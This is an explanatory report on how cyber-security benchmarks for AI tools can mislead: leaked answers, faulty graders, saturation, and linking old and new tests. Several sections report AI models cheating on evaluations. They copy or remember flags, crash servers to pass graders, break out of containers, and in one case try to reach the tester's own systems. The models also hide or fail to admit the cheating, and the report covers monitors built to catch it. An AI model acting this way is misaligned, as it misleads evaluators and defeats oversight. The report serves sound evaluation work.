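The share of flags with neither an attack nor confirmed reasoning behind them ranged from 8.6% on the CTFTiny benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench. The correction depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. The stricter rule also changed the models' ranking, but there were only six models and their scores all dropped by similar amounts, so small differences could have caused the changes.

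The 1.6% figure is a minimum for the influence of leaked answers, because the record reveals a remembered flag only if the model states it without carrying out an attack. If a model remembers the route from a published solution and follows it, the record looks like that of a genuine attack. The count of 17 remembered or looked-up flags is therefore consistent with Lee and colleagues' concern about contamination.

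Milner and colleagues asked security researchers to judge a sample of 92 cases without seeing the original verdicts. The security researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had occurred and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had. The language models had no official solutions for comparison, and on very easy tasks a proper attack can look much like a shortcut.

Two of the study's cases involved broken tasks. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target over the network and took the flag from a solution published online. In the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed, called the task "well-known" and stated the flag from memory. A benchmark that checked only the flag would have counted both as successes, even though nobody could have solved either task as intended.

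### Graders that accept the wrong result

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) separate problems with a task from problems with its grading. A task is valid if only tools with the ability being tested can solve it, so a task that exposes its flag is invalid. The grading is valid if the grader reports success exactly when the tool has succeeded. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks, most of them outside security. Seven had invalid tasks and seven had invalid grading.

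They then re-examined CVE-Bench, which asks a tool to exploit known flaws in web applications. Its grader checks whether the tool has achieved one of several specified kinds of attack, and two of those checks were faulty:

- For one attack on databases, the grader looked for a particular command in the database's log but didn't check that the database had executed it. A failed attack could therefore pass, which raised measured performance by 32.5%.
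- Another attack should make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only that something had contacted the server, and the tool could do that directly. After the researchers closed this route, success rates fell by 10%.

Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points in total. The two separate figures add up to more than that, perhaps because some runs benefited from both faults. Scores from before and after the corrections aren't comparable, even if both are labelled CVE-Bench.

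NIST found another fault in its internal version of CVE-Bench. In at least 4.8% of the logs, a model passed by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

A tool can benefit from a faulty grader by accident. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a tool writes a small program to test some software. The test program crashes because of its own bug, but the tool reports a flaw in the software, and the grader awards the point because it checks only for a crash.

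Designers can catch some of these faults with little effort by running a tool that does nothing. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that such a tool would succeed 38% of the time, because some requests were impossible and, for those, the grader only checked that nothing had changed. Designers should also run a known correct solution, since faults can lower scores too. In one section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to outside websites lowered a leading tool's score by 28 points.

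### How often models break the rules

In July 2026 AISI published an analysis of rule-breaking in its own cyber tests, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models, with 475 runs each:

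| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The table shows attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a capability score, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. The table therefore doesn't mean that 14.1% of GPT-5.4's successes were false.

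AISI detected the attempts with an automated monitor, a language model that reads each run's actions and reasoning. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found. The monitor may still miss some attempts, so AISI describes the rates as lower bounds. This description is correct only if false alarms are rare. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs, it would add about nine cases to each model's total.

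If the runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 11% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and about 6% to 11% for Mythos Preview. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but the monitor might. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the monitor may find some kinds of cheating more easily than others. Choosing between two models based on a gap of one or two points would be risky.

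Asking the models whether they had cheated was less reliable than using the monitor. They didn't consistently admit it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40%.

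AISI's most serious case also involved a broken task. AISI had accidentally made a test impossible to solve, and the model tried to reach AISI's own systems through an outside online service. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Cheating rates can be very different on other tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. CheatBench uses different tasks and models from AISI's analysis, so its figures don't show that cheating has increased since then.

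### Whether a shortcut is evidence of skill

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that cheating on a security test uses the same ability the test is meant to measure. Testing an AI model on translation reveals little about whether it can break into the computer running the test, but a tool for attacking computers is supposed to find weaknesses and get around restrictions, and the test's own computers may have weaknesses too. If the task is to find a subtle flaw in well-checked cryptographic software, breaking out of the test environment may be easier. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target.

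This argument is convincing for attacks on the test environment itself, which can take real skill. It applies much less to copying a published flag, remembering one or reading one left in plain view, which together accounted for 168 of the 171 unearned flags in Milner and colleagues' study. A high rate of attempted cheating is also poor evidence of skill, because AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI thinks training methods have a large influence on that rate.

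A shortcut can invalidate a measurement and still demonstrate skill. Suppose a tester asks a tool to find a flaw in a program, and the tool breaks out of its container and takes the answer from the host computer. The tester still doesn't know whether the tool can find flaws in programs, so the run shouldn't count as a success on that task. But an AI developer deciding whether to release the model should treat the breakout as an important finding, perhaps a more worrying one than success on the task would have been. A buyer should treat it as a failure to stay within the permitted targets. Recording all of this requires a profile with separate entries for skill and control rather than a single score.

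A useful test of a shortcut is whether it would work on a real target. Passwords left in files are common on real networks, so a tool that finds and uses one deserves credit even if the exercise's designers had planned a harder route. A published solution to the exercise has no equivalent on a company's network. Crashing a server is less clear. Real attackers do it, but a crash doesn't give them control of the server, and few customers would want a penetration test to cause one.

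### Three time horizons for one model

The treatment of disputed runs can matter more than anything else in a result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release on a set of software tasks and tried to estimate its time horizon at a 50% success rate. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

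| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How the tester counts attempts that broke the task's rules can have a large effect on the measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with four legitimate successes, three legitimate failures and three attempts that broke the rules. Its success rate is 40% if those three count as failures, 57% if the tester excludes them, and 70% if they count as successes. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon in the first case and within it in the other two. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks in a set, the tester can only estimate the horizon by extending the trend beyond them,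 so small changes in the scores move the estimate a long way.

None of the three rules shows how the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed every time, so that estimate is probably too low. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

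The rule also affects the model's rank. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would have appeared far ahead of both.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable, but it means METR's own test didn't settle the question. METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which should make long horizons easier to estimate. Testers will still have to decide how to count disputed attempts.

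### Remedies and their limits

A canary string, the unique marker mentioned earlier, lets AI developers find a benchmark's files in their training data and remove them. A tester can also check whether a finished model can reproduce the string, which would be strong evidence that it was trained on the files. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have learned from the files without memorising it, or from someone else's published solution that left it out.

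Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest putting canaries in the test environment too, in places that a tool has no legitimate reason to read. If one of these strings appears in a tool's output, the tester knows that the tool has reached something it shouldn't have. But a tool may read a canary without repeating it, or take a shortcut that the designers didn't think to mark.

Isolation addresses rule-breaking and online lookups more directly. The tester can keep the answers on a separate machine and block the tool's internet access. However, professionals look up manuals and download programs, so a tool without internet access may seem less capable than it is. For this reason, AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber tests. A stored copy of useful documentation and programs is a good compromise, as long as someone checks it for published solutions.

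Isolation can also fail, especially against the tools that are best at breaking out. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose spending up to a fixed amount, such as $10,000, on an AI agent that attacks the test environment. If the agent fails, and tools can solve the real tasks for less than that amount, the tools' scores are more likely to reflect real ability. The tester would need to repeat this check as models improve.

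Isolation can't remove answers a model has already memorized. Private tests and new tasks make leaked answers less likely, but none of these measures fixes a faulty grader.

NIST also recommends stating in the prompt what a tool may and may not do, which makes violations easier to identify. According to IT Brew, simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so two labs with different prompts may get different scores from the same model.

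Testers also need to review the records, because prevention won't stop every case. A keyword search isn't enough. One that Milner and colleagues tried flagged 28% of the executed attacks and 29% of the unsupported solves, so it barely distinguished between them. The reviewer has to follow the order of actions and results. Language models can do most of this reading, and people can then check the disputed cases and a random sample of the rest. AISI warns that outside evaluators may not have enough time for this if developers release models quickly.

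Readers also need to know who controls what the reviewers publish. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says OpenAI's review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any conclusions, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

After the review, the tester should publish the number of disputed runs and three scores: one that counts those runs as failures, one that leaves them out and one that counts them as successes. If all three scores lead to the same decision, the dispute doesn't matter much. If they don't, the tester should close the loophole and run the affected tasks again, because no scoring rule can replace the missing measurement.

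## How results go out of date

Even if a tool earned its score fairly, the score may mislead someone who reads it six months later. Three kinds of change can cause this, and each calls for a different response:

| What has changed | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool, because its model changed | The success rate on the same tasks rises or falls | Retest on the same tasks |
| The systems companies use, so the targets no longer resemble them | The targets run old software or lack defences that are now common | Write new tasks |
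| The best tools, which now solve nearly everything | Several tools score close to 100% | Add harder tasks to extend the scale |

The wrong response to an outdated result wastes money. Retesting on a saturated benchmark produces another score near 100%, and writing harder puzzles about old software doesn't make the software more current.

Vendors don't always announce a change of model, but a buyer can watch for one by running a small, fixed set of tasks every month. If a tool that usually solves about 15 of 20 tasks solves only 8, the buyer should run the full test again.

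Outdated targets are harder to notice because scores on them may go up. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a hypothetical benchmark built in 2024 from flaws in open-source programs. By 2026, developers have fixed most of the flaws, and descriptions of them are online. A tool trained in 2026 scores higher because it has memorized the published fixes, but the benchmark contains none of the new kinds of flaw that have since become common. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suspect that training on the general format of security tests can raise a model's scores even if it has never seen the tasks.

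A security benchmark task based on one version of a browser goes out of date as fast as people disclose and repair that version's flaws. Tasks about weak passwords or excessive permissions may stay realistic for years, because companies keep making the same mistakes.

Irregular's short tasks show saturation. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85%. On Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. The short tasks could not measure how much better it was because it had already reached the maximum score. On evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%, well below the maximum, so those scores are evidence that their evasion abilities are similar.

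### A finding that aged before publication

On 14 August 2025, a workshop accepted *Evaluating the capabilities of AI-based penetration testing tools*, the paper that proposed the twelve criteria. Springer published it eight and a half months later, on 1 May 2026. In the abstract, Ophoff and colleagues state that fully autonomous solutions "are not yet evident" and mention numerous advances in the past 18 months. A reader in May 2026 would assume those 18 months began in November 2024, but counting back from the acceptance date gives February 2024. The volume contains revised papers, so some of the text may be newer than the acceptance date.

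Testers had already measured a good deal by the time the paper came out. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in 2025 models began completing expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require ten or more years of experience. In April 2026 AISI reported that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, without human help.

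This doesn't prove the abstract wrong. The Last Ones had no defenders, and a professional penetration test also involves agreeing on its scope and writing a report. There may still have been no product in May 2026 that did all of this alone. But a reader would have been wrong to conclude from the abstract that AI couldn't carry out a long attack on a network without a person.

Negative findings like this one go out of date faster than positive ones, because a claim that no tool can do something becomes false as soon as one tool does it. A report that a particular tool took over the network in August 2025 stays true. Authors can keep a negative finding accurate by dating it, for example by writing that they found no fully autonomous tool in papers published before a certain month.

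The twelve criteria may stay useful longer than the review's findings, because the definitions of their levels don't change when products improve. But a criterion stops distinguishing between products once most of them reach its top level.

AISI's estimates of how quickly the cyber time horizon doubles give a rough idea of how much models improved in the 8.5 months the paper awaited publication. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(8.5/*d*) in that time. AISI first estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which implies a factor of about 2.1. Its later estimate of 4.7 months implies a factor of about 3.5.

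### How AISI measures the time horizon

AISI uses its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks that test skills such as taking programs apart and attacking websites. The method has four steps:

1. Give each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. Run each model on the tasks, with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens.
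3. From the success rates, estimate the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time.
4. Fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, and read the doubling time from the curve.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning AISI would expect it to complete 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The figure doesn't describe how long the model itself works.

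In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published that figure in December, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) emerged. AISI describes the change as an acceleration. Leaving out any one model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it didn't depend on a single unusual result.

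The choice of starting date also affects a doubling time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, gives about 5 months from an earlier analysis of five cyber benchmarks. The last column here applies each rate to the 8.5 months between the paper's acceptance and its publication:

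| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 8.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 1.8 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.1 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.8 times |
| Peters | About 5 months | 3.2 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.5 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 4.1 times |

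The estimates for recent years are fairly close, although they are based on different tasks. They are not fully independent, because they all rely on human working times and probably on many of the same models.

### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the two models had nearly saturated the suite. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token limit.

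A tester can locate a model's 80% horizon only with tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the model completes every task up to 12 hours long, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. Extending the fitted curve requires an assumption about how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and AISI says its tasks are too short to show this for the newest models.

Limiting tokens helps because models fail more often, but the resulting doubling time applies only to that limit. AISI found a steeper trend with 50 million tokens, equivalent to a doubling time almost 40% shorter.

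AISI's latest published estimate of the doubling time for this horizon appears to be 4.7 months. No title in its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 mentions a newer one. In December, according to The Jakarta Post, AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow down, but this judgement about the direction of progress doesn't replace a measured rate.

Harder tests can also saturate quickly. According to Engadget, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve its hardened range, Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in the first round of tests. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubles in the five months AISI took to build the range.

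A test that no longer separates tools by success rate may still separate them by time or cost. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6 Astra's median time was nearly three times GPT-6.2 Astra's. Measuring speed is much cheaper than building another range, but it can't show whether the faster model could also solve a harder network.

### Linking an old test to a new one

When a laboratory replaces a saturated test, it needs a way to compare new scores with old ones, such as the time humans take to complete the tasks. METR (2026) notes that comparison with human abilities helps evaluators generalise to entirely new tasks, but that many benchmarks that rely on it stop being useful as models get very good.

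Even before then, horizons from different tests may not be comparable. Peters found that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, while Lyptus put it at about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. A thirtyfold increase would take about two years at Peters's own rate, but Lyptus's models were at most about a year newer than Peters's, which dated from 2025. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. For example, Peters's human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests.

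Shared tasks provide a link that doesn't depend on human times. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each tool an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. The probability of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A tool whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time. The success rate depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Two tests analysed separately will usually have different zero points.

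In this invented example, a laboratory tested tool A on an old test and tool B on a new one, and ten tasks appear in both:

1. On the old test's scale, tool A has an ability of 1.5 and the shared tasks have an average difficulty of 2.
2. On the new test's scale, tool B has an ability of 0.5 and the same tasks have an average difficulty of −1.
3. The shared tasks are 3 units lower on the new scale, so the laboratory adds 3 to every value from the new test.
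4. Tool B's ability becomes 3.5, which is 2 units above tool A's. On a task that A completes half the time, B should succeed about 88% of the time.

The link works only if the shared tasks are as hard in the new test as they were in the old one. Suppose their answers have leaked, making them seem one unit easier. The laboratory would add 4 instead of 3 and overestimate B's ability by one unit. It can check for this by calculating the shift from each shared task separately. If nine tasks give a shift of about 3 and one gives 6, that task has probably leaked or changed.

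A larger token budget can also make the shared tasks easier. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide range.

Saturation weakens the link as well. Suppose tool C's ability is 3 units above a shared task's difficulty and tool D's is 5 units above it:

| | Tool C | Tool D |
|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | 3 | 5 |
| Success rate | 95.3% | 99.3% |
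| Chance of ten successes in ten | 62% | 94% |

Ten runs of each tool barely separate C from D, even though D is as far above C as B was above A. Both would get a perfect score in the same comparison 58% of the time. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 250 runs of each tool, by the sample-size approximation used earlier. Using harder tasks would help much more than adding runs. On a task 4 units harder, C would succeed 27% of the time and D 73%, and about 18 runs of each would be enough.

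The same numbers show how uncertain a time horizon can be. Suppose the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and difficulty rises by one unit each time the length doubles. C's 80% horizon would then be about 37 hours and D's about 147, but ten successes in ten attempts at that task would be consistent with either.

Shared tasks should therefore be neither very easy nor nearly impossible for the tools on both sides of the comparison. Such tasks are hard to find after a large jump in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy and the Astra models succeeded in almost all of theirs, so an all-or-nothing result on that network can't show how far apart they are. The laboratory would need tasks of intermediate difficulty, or partial credit for each step completed.

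The Rasch model also assumes that one number describes a tool's ability. That assumption may fail, because in Irregular's results GPT-6 Astra was ahead at exploiting flaws but not at evading detection. If a new test contained many more evasion tasks, a single scale could make GPT-6 Astra appear to have got worse. A separate scale for each skill would avoid this, but each scale would need shared tasks.

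AISI has used a simpler comparison for open-weight models, matching each one to an older closed model that performs about as well on the same kinds of test. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A lag in months is easy to understand and doesn't require a numerical scale of ability. But the method still fails if both models solve nearly every task.

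### Ways to keep a test current

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose that a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index. Statisticians track the price of a representative basket of goods and change the basket as people's purchases change. A benchmark's designers could similarly replace some tasks every six months to match the software and defences that companies use. If they run the same tools on the old and new versions of the benchmark at the same time, they can link the two sets of scores.

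This method preserves long-term comparisons best, but they become less precise with every revision. If each link has a standard error of 0.3 units and the errors are independent, nine revisions produce a standard error of 0.9, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 71% success rate. The score also changes meaning, because a basket that adds cloud services measures a somewhat different ability. The designers have to decide what share of the basket those services should make up.

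Live competitions replace all the tasks at once. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to fuzzing contests, which run new rounds every few months. Fuzzing finds flaws by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Every entrant faces the same fresh tasks, so the ranking within a round is fair and leaked answers are unlikely. But a score of 40% in March can't be compared directly with 50% in September, because the September tasks may be easier. To compare rounds, organisers could enter the same tool in each one as a reference. The tool would need to use a model that no provider can withdraw, and organisers would have to replace the tool when it started to solve almost everything or almost nothing.

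A third approach is to generate tasks automatically from new records in the CVE catalogue of known flaws, which could give designers a regular supply of new tasks. However, the supply depends on what researchers find and report, so one batch may consist mostly of website flaws and the next mostly of memory errors. Scores from different batches are comparable only if the designers control the mix and measure the difficulty. New tasks also go out of date quickly. A flaw disclosed in June is new to a model whose training data end in May, but may not be new to one trained in August, so a fair comparison needs flaws disclosed after both models' training data end.

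AI agents could write the tasks too, and make them harder as the tested tools improve. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that this can become circular. If the agent that writes the tasks has the same blind spots as the tool under test, the benchmark will leave out the flaws that the tool misses. They suggest using a variety of models to limit the problem.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also consider testing agents on real systems in current use, as companies already do when they pay outsiders to report flaws. The targets would always be up to date, but the tester would lose control of the conditions and might damage something. They think a hybrid may be more practical, with a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and a live set drawn from recent flaws and contests. Testers could also compare scores on the two sets. If a tool gains 20 points on the stable set and none on the live one, it may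 have learned the old tasks instead of becoming better at attacks.

The cheapest remedy is to print a version and an expiry date on every rating. A certificate could list the versions of the tool, the model and the test, and lapse after six months or when the vendor changes the model, whichever comes first. Ratings from the same version of the test would be comparable while they were valid. An expired rating would give no estimate of the tool's current ability, so a record of progress over several years would have gaps wherever nobody had paid for a retest.

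The cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Help Net Security reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

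Choosing how long a rating should remain valid is difficult. A certifier that wanted ratings to lapse once the time horizon had doubled would have chosen 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them.

The period should also depend on what the rating claims. A finding that a tool can take over a certain network remains good evidence as long as the tool and the network stay the same. But a finding that a model can't do so may become false even if the model never changes, because someone may build a better harness for it or give it a larger token budget. A certifier should therefore give negative findings earlier expiry dates.
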